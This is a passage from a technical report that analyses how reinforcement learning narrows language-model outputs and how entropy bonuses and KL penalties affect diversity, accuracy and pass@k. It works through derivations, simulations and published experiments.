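The extra term, (m_S − m_F)H, can't be right. Adding a constant to every advantage changes m_S − m_F but leaves the average update unchanged, as explained in the discussion of baselines, so the expected change in entropy can't depend on that constant to first order. The error comes from an approximation in the proof that fails when all advantages are equal. The term's sign doesn't fit the paper's explanation either. With more weight on successes, the term is positive and would raise entropy, yet Decugis and colleagues say that it accelerates the collapse.

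A short calculation shows what the balance does change. Let P be the probability of a correct answer, and let g_S and g_F be the average gradients of the log-probability over correct and wrong answers. Because the gradient of the log-probability averages zero under the policy,

P·g_S + (1 − P)·g_F = 0

If each success has weight w_S and each failure has weight −w_F, the average update is therefore

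w_S·P·g_S − w_F(1 − P)·g_F = (w_S + w_F)·P·g_S

This holds for any network, provided that the samples come from the current policy. On a single prompt, changing the balance alters the average update's length but not its direction. It also alters the noise, because the two weights are equivalent to multiplying the reward by w_S + w_F after subtracting a baseline of

b = w_F/(w_S + w_F)

Giving more weight to successes thus amounts to lowering the baseline, and giving more weight to failures amounts to raising it. In Chung and colleagues' grid experiment, entropy fell faster with low baselines than with high baselines that had the same gradient variance. The balance between successes and failures can also affect entropy by changing which prompts contribute most, and through clipping or the reuse of old samples.

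Decugis and colleagues tested the balance on Qwen2.5-7B, which they had first fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, and on the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model. They trained the smaller model on 25,000 competitive programming problems and the larger one on the same set without the easy problems. In one variant, they gave failures twice the weight they have in GRPO without division by the standard deviation. At a success rate of 30%, this is equivalent to raising the baseline from 0.30 to 0.46.

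The variant kept entropy higher and improved quickly at first, but the smaller model's pass@100 on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, was 60.5%, compared with 62.5% for GRPO. Across the training methods, entropy didn't correlate with pass@100. Decugis and colleagues attribute the weak results of failure-heavy training to weight changes concentrated in a single direction. In the 7B model, up to 90% of the change was in the output layer, and much of it suppressed tokens that don't belong in code.

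Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, tested a larger change by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with the advantages of correct answers multiplied or divided by ten. At a success rate of 30%, these changes are equivalent to baselines of 0.04 and 0.81, respectively. Entropy fell most steeply when the advantages were multiplied and rose when they were divided. Dividing them also gave better pass@k than GRPO on all three benchmarks, although those runs could become unstable late in training.

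This experiment supports a link between the balance and entropy but doesn't isolate it, because changing the balance also changes the size of the updates. At a success rate of 30%, the tenfold increase makes the average update 7.3 times as long, and the tenfold reduction makes it 0.37 times as long. Yu, Chen and colleagues report a single learning rate for all runs. An optimiser that rescales the gradient would remove part of the difference, but the rest could make one run collapse sooner just because it takes larger steps. Decugis and colleagues found that larger gradients went with faster entropy collapse, so they adjusted the learning rates.

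In both studies, updates weighted toward failures preserved entropy, but the results conflict on whether they improve pass@k. One study changed the weighting much more than the other, and the two also used different models, tasks and lengths of training.

### Better single answers, fewer problems solved in many attempts

RLVR usually raises pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, but researchers dispute its effect on pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct, when *k* is large. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that this training mainly makes a model more likely to use abilities it already has. Yu, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with the base model and found results consistent with this view. GRPO clearly improved pass@1 on the math benchmarks MATH, AMC23 and AIME 2025, but its advantage shrank as *k* grew. At *k* = 256, it scored below the base model on MATH and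 AMC23.

Such a crossing can occur even if the model gets worse on only a few problems. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%. Training raises the first success rate to 100% and lowers the second to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 50%, while average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 51%.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from Decugis and colleagues, who measured pass@k on 879 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v5 both before and after reinforcement learning.

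| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 21.9% | 59.7% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after REINFORCE | 40.7% | 60.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after GRPO | 52.6% | 71.8% | 80.6% |
| Code World Model 32B, before | 51.6% | 75.6% | 85.1% |
| Code World Model 32B, after GRPO | 77.3% | 89.0% | 92.0% |

With GRPO, the smaller model gained 30.7 points in pass@1 and 9.4 in pass@100, so training without an entropy bonus doesn't always lower pass@100. On LiveCodeBench v5, REINFORCE nearly doubled pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@100. On the newer v6, it raised pass@100 from 52.2% to 55.8%, so the small loss on v5 is weak evidence of a general effect.

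The 7B model's results on mathematics, which wasn't part of its reinforcement learning, were less clear. After GRPO, pass@100 rose from 78.1% to 81.4% on AIME 2024 and fell from 70.8% to 68.3% on AIME 2025. Both changes are small compared with the reported uncertainty.

Several differences could explain why the two teams reached opposite results. Yu, Chen and colleagues started from a base model and went up to 256 attempts, while Decugis and colleagues started from fine-tuned models and, in the comparison above, stopped at 100. Decugis and colleagues also limited answer length (to about 8,000 tokens for the smaller model), so part of their gain may come from learning to finish in time. Lucky guesses matter more in mathematics, where a checker often tests only the final number. A model that guesses the right number in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of guessing it at least once in 256 attempts.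 Training that removes such guesses lowers pass@256 without removing a valid strategy.

A real drop at large *k* means correct answers have become rarer on some problems. The exact gradient for a single prompt never lowers the accuracy on that prompt. The AMC23 problems are newer than the MATH dataset, so a drop on them must have come from updates on the training problems, which changed weights the model also uses for AMC23. Training may strengthen a method that works on most problems and weaken another that a few problems need.

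Pass@k doesn't measure how many different solutions a model uses, so GRPO could have removed all but one solution to each problem in the table and still raised pass@100. Comparing trained models with each other also can't show whether training removed anything. Xu and colleagues, for example, report pass@64 on AIME 2024 for seven training methods, including GRPO at 65.6%, but not for the starting model.

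### The early debate over chat models

An earlier dispute shows that a missing comparison can lead researchers to blame the wrong cause. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) reported that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI instruction-following model, gave almost the same answer every time it was asked whether bugs are real, often assigning more than 99% probability to a single next token. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. An older base model, davinci, spread its answers fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

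The original title gave the cause as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences. Conjecture added a correction after learning that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated answers, without reinforcement learning. The observations were still valid, but they weren't evidence about RLHF.

Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model didn't show the same preference for 97. The post first used davinci as the base model for comparison, but a commenter pointed out that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both came from code-davinci-002. When the post added code-davinci-002, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across four random-number prompts.

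The follow-up also revisited a story prompt for which text-davinci-002's stories repeatedly ended with the narrator leaving. Someone also left in six of ten samples from davinci. These samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.3, which itself narrows a model's output, so they are weak evidence of how davinci behaves at ordinary settings. They do show that a repeated ending alone can't establish that later training caused the repetition.

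A model's narrow output distribution is evidence about a training stage only if the model produced a wider distribution just before that stage, with the same prompts and sampling settings. There is no such comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol's narrow output on the colouring problems.

Four prompts about random numbers couldn't rule out a narrowing caused by RLHF either. One commenter on the Conjecture follow-up found that text-davinci-003 wrote far more monotonous poetry than text-davinci-002, and suggested that token entropy might miss this. The commenter gave the example of a model trained with too much reinforcement learning, whose stories all end in a wedding party. Such a model may have many likely words to sample from at every step and still reach the same ending.

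## What does an entropy bonus do, and how large must it be?

An entropy bonus changes the quantity that training maximises. Instead of the mean reward J alone, the objective becomes

J(π) + βH(π)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and the coefficient β sets how much reward one nat of entropy is worth. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, credit the technique to a 1991 paper by Williams and Peng. It became common in deep reinforcement learning after Mnih and colleagues used it in their A3C algorithm in 2016 to stop policies from becoming deterministic too early.

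The bonus acts like an extra reward of −β log π(a) for each sampled output. At β = 0.02, an output with 99% of the probability receives an extra 0.0002, and one with 1% receives an extra 0.092. As before, calculations without a cited source are original to this report and assume one independent logit per output.

### The policy that maximises reward plus entropy

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the objective. The derivative of the objective with respect to π(a) is r_a − β(log π(a) + 1), so this expression must have the same value for every output. Solving for π(a) gives the optimal policy:

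π*(a) = exp(r_a/β) / Σ_b exp(r_b/β)

The log-ratio of two outputs' probabilities is therefore (r_i − r_j)/β. If their rewards are equal, so are their probabilities, for any positive β. The objective now depends on how probability is split between correct answers.

When rewards differ, the optimal policy depends heavily on β. If one output's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the optimal policy favors it by 2.7:1 at β = 0.1, 148:1 at β = 0.02, and about 10⁴³:1 at β = 0.001. A small bonus can spread probability over answers with exactly the same reward, but it does little to keep probability on an answer that a grader scores slightly lower.

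The optimum gives equal shares to equally rewarded outputs rather than to strategies. In the earlier example, strategy A has 30 wordings and strategy B has one, and the policy starts with a 60:40 split between them. If all 31 wordings earn the same reward, the optimum gives each the same probability, so the split between strategies becomes 97:3. The effective number of strategies falls from 1.96 to 1.15 even though the entropy of the correct answers rises. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar raise a related objection to relying on entropy alone, which is that it ignores what the outputs contain.

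### The cost in wrong answers

The optimal policy also gives some probability to every wrong output. With K correct outputs that earn 1 and N wrong ones that earn 0, the share of wrong outputs is

N / (N + K·exp(1/β))

Suppose 3 outputs are correct and a million are wrong. At β = 0.1, each correct output is about 22,000 times as likely as each wrong one, but the wrong ones together hold 94% of the probability because there are so many of them. At β = 0.05, the ratio is 485 million and the wrong outputs hold 0.07%. The two groups have equal shares at β = 0.079, which is 1/log(N/K).

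The graph-colouring puzzle allows a much larger β. Four of its 27 possible replies made of the digits 1, 2 and 3 are valid, so β = 0.1 leaves only 0.03% of the probability on wrong replies. Longer answers usually have a much higher ratio of wrong to correct outputs. If an answer has 100 positions and only one in ten choices at each position keeps it correct, log(N/K) is about 230, and β must be below about 0.004 for the correct answers to hold most of the probability.

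These values of β apply to the entropy per answer. If every answer has L tokens, a coefficient c on the average entropy per token is equivalent to β = c/L, so a coefficient of 0.01 with 1,000-token answers gives β = 0.00001.

Lochab and colleagues claim in their Theorem 5.2 that when β is below a threshold, the only optimal policy divides all the probability evenly among the correct outputs and gives none to wrong ones. The formula for π* contradicts this, because an exponential is never zero.

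The proof's bound on the change in entropy is wrong. The proof moves probability ε from wrong outputs to a correct one, which raises the mean reward by ε. It then bounds the change in entropy by ε log M, where M is the number of possible outputs. But removing an output with very small probability ε lowers the entropy by about ε log(1/ε), which exceeds any fixed multiple of ε once ε is small enough.

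In the example with a million wrong outputs, log M is 13.8, so the proof would allow any β below 0.072. Suppose β = 0.05 and a wrong output has probability 10⁻¹⁰. Moving that probability to a correct output with a one-third share adds 10⁻¹⁰ to the mean reward but reduces the entropy by 22.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. This lowers the entropy bonus by 1.15 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the move makes the objective worse. The theorem does hold in the limit as β goes to zero, and the split among the correct outputs is even at every positive β.

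*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly states that a regularised optimum gives every output a nonzero probability, but wrongly infers from this that the policy can't collapse onto a few outputs. At β = 0.001, an output with a reward 0.1 below the best has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴³, which is far too small for the output to appear in practice.

### How the bonus restores an even split

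The optimum doesn't determine how fast training approaches it. Let outputs A and B earn the same reward, let p be the probability of A, and let d = log(p/(1 − p)) be their log-ratio. For two outputs, the entropy gradient given earlier, −π_a(log π_a + H), is −p(1 − p)d for A and the opposite for B, so the bonus changes the log-ratio in each update by

−2ηβ·d·p(1 − p)

The change always reduces the lead. It is largest at a split of about 82:18, then fades as p(1 − p) shrinks, falling to a fifth of its maximum at 99:1 and 3% at 99.9:0.1. As an output becomes rarer, its extra reward grows only logarithmically, while its influence on the gradient falls in proportion to its probability.

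The natural policy gradient removes this dependence on probability. Its change per update is −ηβd, which doesn't shrink near collapse. The table gives the number of updates that the exact gradient needs to restore a 60:40 split, with η = 0.1, β = 0.02 and no noise.

| Starting split | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 2,400 | 840 |
| 99:1 | 8,800 | 1,200 |
| 99.9:0.1 | 46,000 | 1,400 |

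Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use the natural-gradient form in their equation for the log-ratio. They prove that even an entropy term with a coefficient of 0.0001 or less makes training converge to a single policy in which every output keeps some probability. Their theorem covers only the noise-free dynamics and does not give a convergence time. At a coefficient of 0.0001 and η = 0.1, halving the log-ratio of two equally rewarded outputs takes about 69,000 updates.

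Lochab and colleagues argue in an appendix that maximising entropy preserves the feedback loop behind collapse, because likely outputs dominate the entropy gradient. They are right that this gradient has little effect on rare outputs. But when two outputs are equally rewarded, the gradient never increases the more likely one's lead, however weak the gradient becomes.

While the policy still makes errors, the bonus has to overcome a systematic push towards the leading answer. Under REINFORCE, this push changes the log-ratio of two correct answers by ηε(π_1 − π_2) per update, where ε is the error share. The bonus outweighs the push when ε is below about β near an even split, or below about a tenth of β at 99:1.

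In the earlier example with starting shares of 30%, 20% and 50%, the likelier correct answer's lead over the other correct answer keeps growing without a bonus. In a numerical solution of the same equations with β = 0.02, the lead peaks at about 73:27 after a training time of 50, when errors are at 1.7%, and then slowly shrinks.

GRPO divides the reward part of the update by the group's standard deviation but leaves the entropy bonus unchanged. In groups of eight with rare errors, this multiplies the reward part by about 2.65, so β must exceed roughly 2.65ε to restore a nearly even split. When every answer in a group is correct, the reward part is zero and only the bonus contributes to the update.

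### When noise overpowers the bonus

In the fair game between two outputs that always earn r, each update changes the log-ratio d by zero on average, with variance 4η²r²p(1 − p). If the entropy gradient is computed exactly, the bonus adds an expected change of −2ηβ·d·p(1 − p) per update.

For small steps, the standard formula for a diffusion with expected change m(d) and variance v(d) gives a long-run density proportional to

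(1/v(d)) · exp(∫ 2m(d)/v(d) dd)

The factor p(1 − p) cancels inside the integral, because the noise and the bonus fade at the same rate. It remains in 1/v(d), and since 1/(p(1 − p)) = 4cosh²(d/2), the density is proportional to

cosh²(d/2) · exp(−βd²/(2ηr²))

The cosh² factor grows with the lead, because a lopsided policy changes slowly and so stays lopsided for a long time. The exponential factor comes from the bonus and favours small leads. Near d = 0, the logarithm of the density is approximately d²/4 − βd²/(2ηr²) plus a constant, so the density has a single peak at the even split if β is at least ηr²/2, and two peaks, one on each side, if β is smaller.

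With η = 0.1 and r = 1, the threshold is 0.05. The table gives the share of time a very long run spends at different splits, whichever output leads.

| β | Most common split | Between 60:40 and 40:60 | More lopsided than 90:10 | More lopsided than 99:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.3:0.7, either way | 2% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 50:50 | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 50:50 | 24% | 8% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 50:50 | 38% | 0.5% | practically zero |

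At β = 0.02, the policy that maximises the objective splits its answers 50:50, but the run spends more than half its time at splits more extreme than 99:1. The bonus only doubles the mean time to go from 50:50 to 99:1, from about 5,900 updates to 12,000. Returning from the most common split to 50:50 takes about 37,000 updates on average, and many runs would end before then.

The threshold for two peaks depends on whether we plot d or p. A histogram of p has two peaks whenever β is below ηr², twice the earlier threshold. A wide range of d near either extreme corresponds to a narrow range of p, so the same runs look more concentrated near the extremes of p. At β = 0.07, for example, the histogram of d has one peak and that of p has two. The percentages in the table are the same either way, so they are a safer guide than the number of peaks.

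Averaging the gradient over B samples divides the noise variance by B, which lowers the threshold to ηr²/(2B). A baseline b replaces r with r − b. The next table uses the noise levels from the earlier comparison, again with η = 0.1 and peaks counted in d.

| Training condition | β needed for a single peak |
|---|---|
| One sample, reward 1, no baseline | 0.05 |
| Eight samples, reward 1, no baseline | 0.006 |
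| Eight samples, reward 1, baseline 0.8 | 0.00025 |
| GRPO, group of eight, all correct, grader rejects 10% at random | 0.004 |
| GRPO, group of eight, all correct, perfect grader | any positive value |

If errors remain, the systematic push adds to the requirement. For REINFORCE without a baseline, rewards of 1 and 0 and a small, constant error share ε, the density has a single peak when approximately

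β > ε + η/(2B)

The number of wrong outputs sets an upper limit on β. With 3 correct outputs and a million wrong ones, β must be less than 0.058 to keep errors below 1%. If the two-output threshold roughly holds for three outputs, learning from one sample at η = 0.1 leaves almost no usable range for β. Averaging over eight samples lowers the noise term to 0.006, which leaves a much wider range once the push from the remaining errors has faded.

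The natural gradient's stronger pull doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Adding this pull to the diffusion equation of Fabbricatore and Palyulin gives a long-run density for p proportional to exp(2βH/(ηr²)), which has a single peak at the even split for every positive β. But the equation assumes small steps, and without a baseline the steps are very large when the policy samples a rare output.

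Between those samples, repeated draws of the leader raise its log-ratio until the bonus balances them at about r/β, which would be the optimal log-ratio if the other output earned nothing. At β = 0.02 and r = 1, that means odds of e⁵⁰:1, so the policy would practically never sample the other output again. Subtracting the mean reward as a baseline prevents this, because two outputs with the same constant reward then have zero advantage and only the bonus moves the policy.

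### Penalising distance from a reference policy

A KL penalty subtracts β·KL(π‖π_ref) from the mean reward, where

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy π_ref. This penalty is the same as an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β log π_ref(a), as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows. If the reference is uniform, the extra reward is the same for every output and only the entropy bonus matters. In general, the optimum is

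π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r_a/β)

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives an identity that makes the role of this policy clear:

J(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = −β·KL(π‖π*) + β log Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(a)·exp(r_a/β) over all outputs and doesn't depend on π, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as bringing the policy as close as possible to π*.

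The KL penalty reduces accuracy far less than an entropy bonus does when most possible outputs are nonsense that the reference almost never produces. If the reference is wrong half the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 is wrong only 0.005% of the time, however many wrong outputs exist. The KL penalty also preserves the reference's proportions among correct strategies, regardless of how many wordings each has. Strategies A and B, which start at 60:40, stay at 60:40 instead of ending at 97:3 as they do with the entropy bonus.

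For two equally rewarded outputs, the penalty pulls the log-ratio d towards its value under the reference, d_ref, by 2ηβ(d − d_ref)p(1 − p) per update. This pull also weakens near collapse, and noise can overpower it in the same way. With a 60:40 reference, η = 0.1 and β = 0.02, a single-sample learner without a baseline is usually close to collapse on one of the two outputs. It favours the output that is more likely under the reference about twice as often as the other.

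Rad and colleagues analyse how a KL penalty affects the share of wrong answers. Without the penalty, GRPO drives this error share to 0 if the grader favours correct answers and to 1 if it favours wrong ones. With a penalty towards the reference's error share, the error share has exactly one stable value, strictly between 0 and 1, and a stronger penalty keeps it closer to the reference. The penalty thus limits the damage from a bad grader but also stops a good one from eliminating all errors. The analysis treats the shares within the correct and wrong groups as fixed, so it doesn't cover the choice between correct strategies.

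When rewards are equal, the optimum under KL regularisation preserves the reference's proportions for any positive β, so it needs no tuning. During training, however, a small β can be too weak for a long time to counteract the pressure towards collapse and the sampling noise. Sinha and colleagues write that KL regularisation only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning, which describes the path of training but not the optimum for equal rewards.

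### Is the target itself collapsed?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, locate the problem in the objective. In this paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, they argue that common settings define an optimal policy that is already concentrated on one mode. Better optimisation would then produce more collapse. They start from the log-ratio of two outputs at the optimum:

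log(π*(i)/π*(j)) = log(π_ref(i)/π_ref(j)) + (r_i − r_j)/β

One cause of concentration is a small β combined with unequal rewards. At β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output relative to the lower-reward one by about 10⁴³. A pure entropy bonus has the same problem.

The other cause is an uneven reference. If two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero and the trained policy keeps the reference's ratio between them, whatever the value of β. Lowering β therefore can't make a correct answer that the reference rarely gives more likely relative to an equally rewarded one. In the paper's small simulations, the trained policy never came to favour the correct answer with the lower reference probability.

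When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β determines which output is more likely at the optimum. In one simulation, the output with reward 0.75 had a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the output with reward 1 had −5.95. The two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.132. In the simulation, the more likely output did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

Some researchers use the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), because they expect it to cover more modes. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

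π*(a) = β·π_ref(a)/(Λ − r_a)

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Equal rewards again preserve the reference's ratio. They conclude that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference, not on the direction of the divergence. For unequal rewards, however, the direction can matter enormously. With two outputs that are equally likely under the reference, a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the forward version gives odds of only 200:1, compared with 10⁴³:1 for the usual version.

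The argument is strongest for graded rewards, such as scores from a model of human preferences, where small differences between good answers are common. When rewards are only 1 or 0, all correct answers earn the same reward, so the optimal policy is exactly as diverse among them as the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability. A 95:5 split doesn't meet that definition, even if it existed before training. Yu and colleagues define mode collapse by comparing the policy with its starting point, so preserving that split doesn't count as collapse.

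Their language-model experiment also shows more collapse than an uneven target would explain. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the correct format, using several seeds and several penalty coefficients between 0.001 and 0.03. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model.

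If the base model answered 1 with 90% probability and 2 with 10%, the optimum would have the same probabilities. A run that collapsed to 2 moved away from that optimum. The systematic push and the sampling noise can explain collapse to either answer. Under REINFORCE with one logit per answer, even a coefficient of 0.03 can't counteract the push near an even split while the error rate is above about 3%. The claim by GX-Chen and colleagues that the objective causes collapse regardless of the optimisation algorithm therefore explains only the concentration already in the target, which doesn't account for all the collapse in this experiment.

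### Removing local optima

An entropy bonus can also make a good policy easier to find. Bolland and colleagues show this with a simulated car that starts in a shallow valley and must cross a hill to reach a deeper one. The policy has two parameters, one for how strongly the car steers towards the target and one for the randomness of its actions. The best policy has a return of 71.8, but gradient ascent can get stuck at a local optimum with a return of 62.2.

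One study compared a bonus for the entropy of the actions with one for the entropy of the car's positions. Both eventually removed the local optimum, but the action bonus had a much greater downside.

| Bonus | Weight | Return at the best point of the new objective | Local optimum remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | 0.01 | 71.4 | yes |
| Action entropy | 0.1 | 69.1 | yes |
| Action entropy | 0.5 | 64.1 | no |
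| Position entropy | 0.05 | 71.8 | yes |
| Position entropy | 0.1 | 71.7 | no |
| Position entropy | 1 | 68.6 | no |

The action bonus, which corresponds to the usual entropy bonus, smoothed the objective only at a weight that made the best policy noticeably worse. Bolland and colleagues suggest changing the weight during training to balance these two effects. With a separate logit for every output, the mean reward has no local optima to smooth away, so smoothing can help only when outputs share parameters or the task has a more complicated structure.

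A second experiment tests a reward that the policy rarely finds. An agent starts at the left end of a corridor with 15 tiles and earns a reward only at the right end. It chooses to move right with probability θ, and each move succeeds only 30% of the time. Bolland and colleagues estimated the gradient from eight attempts of 100 steps each. When θ is small, usually none of the attempts reaches the reward, so the estimated reward gradient is zero. The action bonus still pushes θ towards one half, where the agent reaches the reward more often.

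How much the entropy bonus helps depends on how many alternatives there are. The agent has only two actions, so more randomness soon makes the useful one common. If a policy chooses among a million wrong outputs and three correct ones, spreading probability evenly gives the correct outputs a combined probability of 0.0003%, and only about one in 42,000 groups of eight samples contains a correct output.

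## How well do entropy bonuses work in practice?

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms routinely include an entropy bonus, but Cui and colleagues note that most recent work on language models leaves it out. One likely reason is that randomness does far less harm in control tasks, such as steering a simulated robot, than in writing text.

In a control task, an action is usually a number or a short list of numbers. Lehmann describes the usual policy for such tasks: a network outputs the mean and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian distribution, and the policy samples its action from that bell curve. The entropy of a Gaussian is

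H = ½ log(2πeσ²)

The entropy of a Gaussian policy depends only on its standard deviation σ, so the bonus directly affects only the width of the distribution. The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose the reward for action *a* falls by k(a − a*)², where a* is the best action. Noise with standard deviation σ then lowers the average reward by kσ², while a bonus with coefficient β adds β log σ plus a constant. The best compromise is σ² = β/(2k), where the noise lowers the average reward by β/2. A coefficient of 0.01 therefore lowers it by 0.005 per action dimension, however large k is.

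A policy that uses a single Gaussian has only one peak. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the policy can't favour both routes and avoid the middle. So even an entropy bonus that works well in control tasks may do nothing to preserve several modes.

### Choosing a fixed coefficient

Cui and colleagues tested four coefficients for an entropy bonus in language-model training. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of five coefficients on a 7-billion-parameter model that had completed one stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics.

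| Coefficient | Cui and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | little effect on entropy | entropy falls towards zero |
| 0.0005 | not tested | entropy eventually rises sharply |
| 0.001 | little effect on entropy | entropy eventually rises sharply |
| 0.005 | entropy stays steady | entropy eventually rises sharply |
| 0.01 | entropy explodes | entropy eventually rises sharply |

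In the second sweep, entropy rose faster with larger coefficients. All four runs with rising entropy ended in what He et al. call "model collapse", meaning that the model broke down, not that it lost modes.

These results don't rule out a coefficient that is neither too small nor too large. In Cui and colleagues' sweep, 0.005 kept entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than the other baselines'. He and colleagues tested nothing between 0.0001 and 0.0005, so they could have missed a stable value. Lochab and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with coefficients of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, and its average pass@1 stayed within 0.7 points of GRPO's in every case. Their runs lasted only about 300 updates and limited answers to 3,072 tokens.

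An entropy coefficient that works in one run can fail in another. In an earlier pair of runs by He and colleagues, a coefficient of 0.005 preserved entropy better than 0.001 and gave higher test accuracy, but 0.005 was one of the values that later broke the model. They also trained twice with a coefficient of 0.001, changing only the set of mathematics problems, and entropy fell steadily on one set and rose steadily on the other.

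### Why long answers make the choice harder

The length of the answers may explain part of this sensitivity. The earlier conversion of a per-token coefficient c to β = c/L, where L is the number of tokens, assumes that only the entropy is an average over tokens. In the loss that He and colleagues use, the reward part is also an average over tokens, so the two divisions by L cancel. GRPO also divides the advantage by the reward's standard deviation σ, which is at most 0.5 for rewards of 0 and 1. The coefficient on the entropy per answer is therefore roughly

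β = cσ

This ignores the effect of early tokens on the entropy of later ones, which the usual loss also leaves out.

Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the type that He and colleagues trained, average more than 10,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2024 problems. Across 10,000 tokens, an extra 0.1 nats of entropy per token adds 1,000 nats. With σ = 0.5, this equals a reward of 0.05 at c = 0.0001, 0.5 at c = 0.001 and 5 at c = 0.01. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, so at the largest coefficient the model could gain more from extra randomness than from solving the problem.

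Long answers also make the optimal policy change abruptly as the entropy coefficient β increases. By the earlier formula, the log-odds of a wrong answer at the optimum are log(N/K) − 1/β, where N and K are the numbers of wrong and correct answers. Suppose log(N/K) is 2,000, which is 0.2 nats per token over 10,000 tokens. Raising β by 2%, from 0.000495 to 0.000505, then moves the log-odds from about −20 to about +20, so the optimal policy goes from almost always correct to almost always wrong.

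The critical value differs from prompt to prompt. If answers were half as long and had the same number of wrong choices per token, the critical value would be twice as high. This could explain why two sets of mathematics problems gave opposite results at the same coefficient, though He and colleagues don't test this explanation. A training run also might not reach the optimum, so it may keep working for some time with a coefficient above the critical value.

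A coefficient that is too small fails for a different reason. With a coefficient of 0.0001, the optimal policy still spreads probability evenly over correct answers, but the bonus was too weak during training to offset the updates that reduce entropy.

A KL penalty depends on answer length in the same way. Cui et al. found that it kept entropy steady but lowered accuracy. He et al. dropped it after a second training stage in which a coefficient of 0.001 pulled the policy almost back to the reference model and accuracy on AIME 2024 stalled. In principle, a policy that is right half the time could become always right with a KL divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats, per answer. But if its wording also shifts by 0.05 nats per token, that adds 500 nats over a 10,000-token answer, and the penalty applies to the whole divergence.

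### Where the extra entropy goes

A bonus on token entropy rewards any uncertainty about the next token, even if it comes from tokens that make no sense. Entropy can become unstable, and He and colleagues suspect this is because the bonus covers the whole vocabulary and may make many unintended tokens more likely.

A model can meet an entropy target with very little nonsense. Suppose it must keep an average of 0.2 nats per token. It could choose evenly between two suitable words at 29% of the positions and write the rest with certainty, or it could spread 1.2% of the probability at every position evenly over 100,000 unsuitable tokens. Both policies have about the same entropy, but the second has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of writing a 1,000-token answer without an unsuitable token.

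Moving a little probability to unsuitable tokens can also add a lot of entropy, because there are so many of them. If one token has probability 1, moving 1% to a single alternative adds 0.056 nats, while spreading that 1% evenly over 100,000 tokens adds 0.171 nats, about three times as much.

The problem is worst when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, which leaves only the bonus to move the policy. Lochab and colleagues argue that on easy prompts this shifts probability towards wrong answers. To avoid this, He and colleagues leave such groups out of the batch. But when every answer in a group is correct, the bonus can even out the answers' probabilities without overcoming a push towards the most likely one, so leaving these groups out also removes some of the bonus's benefit.

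### The bonus against plain GRPO

Lochab and colleagues compared GRPO with and without an entropy bonus on three models. The table gives the averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, with bonus | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.75% | 41.61% | 74.81% | 74.97% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.38% | 48.00% | 79.69% | 81.74% |
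| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.05% | 31.36% | 68.37% | 69.01% |

The bonus raised average pass@64 on all three models, but the gains come from very few problems. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have 30 problems each, so solving one more problem on either adds 0.67 points to the five-benchmark average, which is more than the first and third models gained. The second model gained 2.05 points, nearly all from solving two more problems on AIME 2024 and one more on AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-7B also lost 2.7 points of pass@1.

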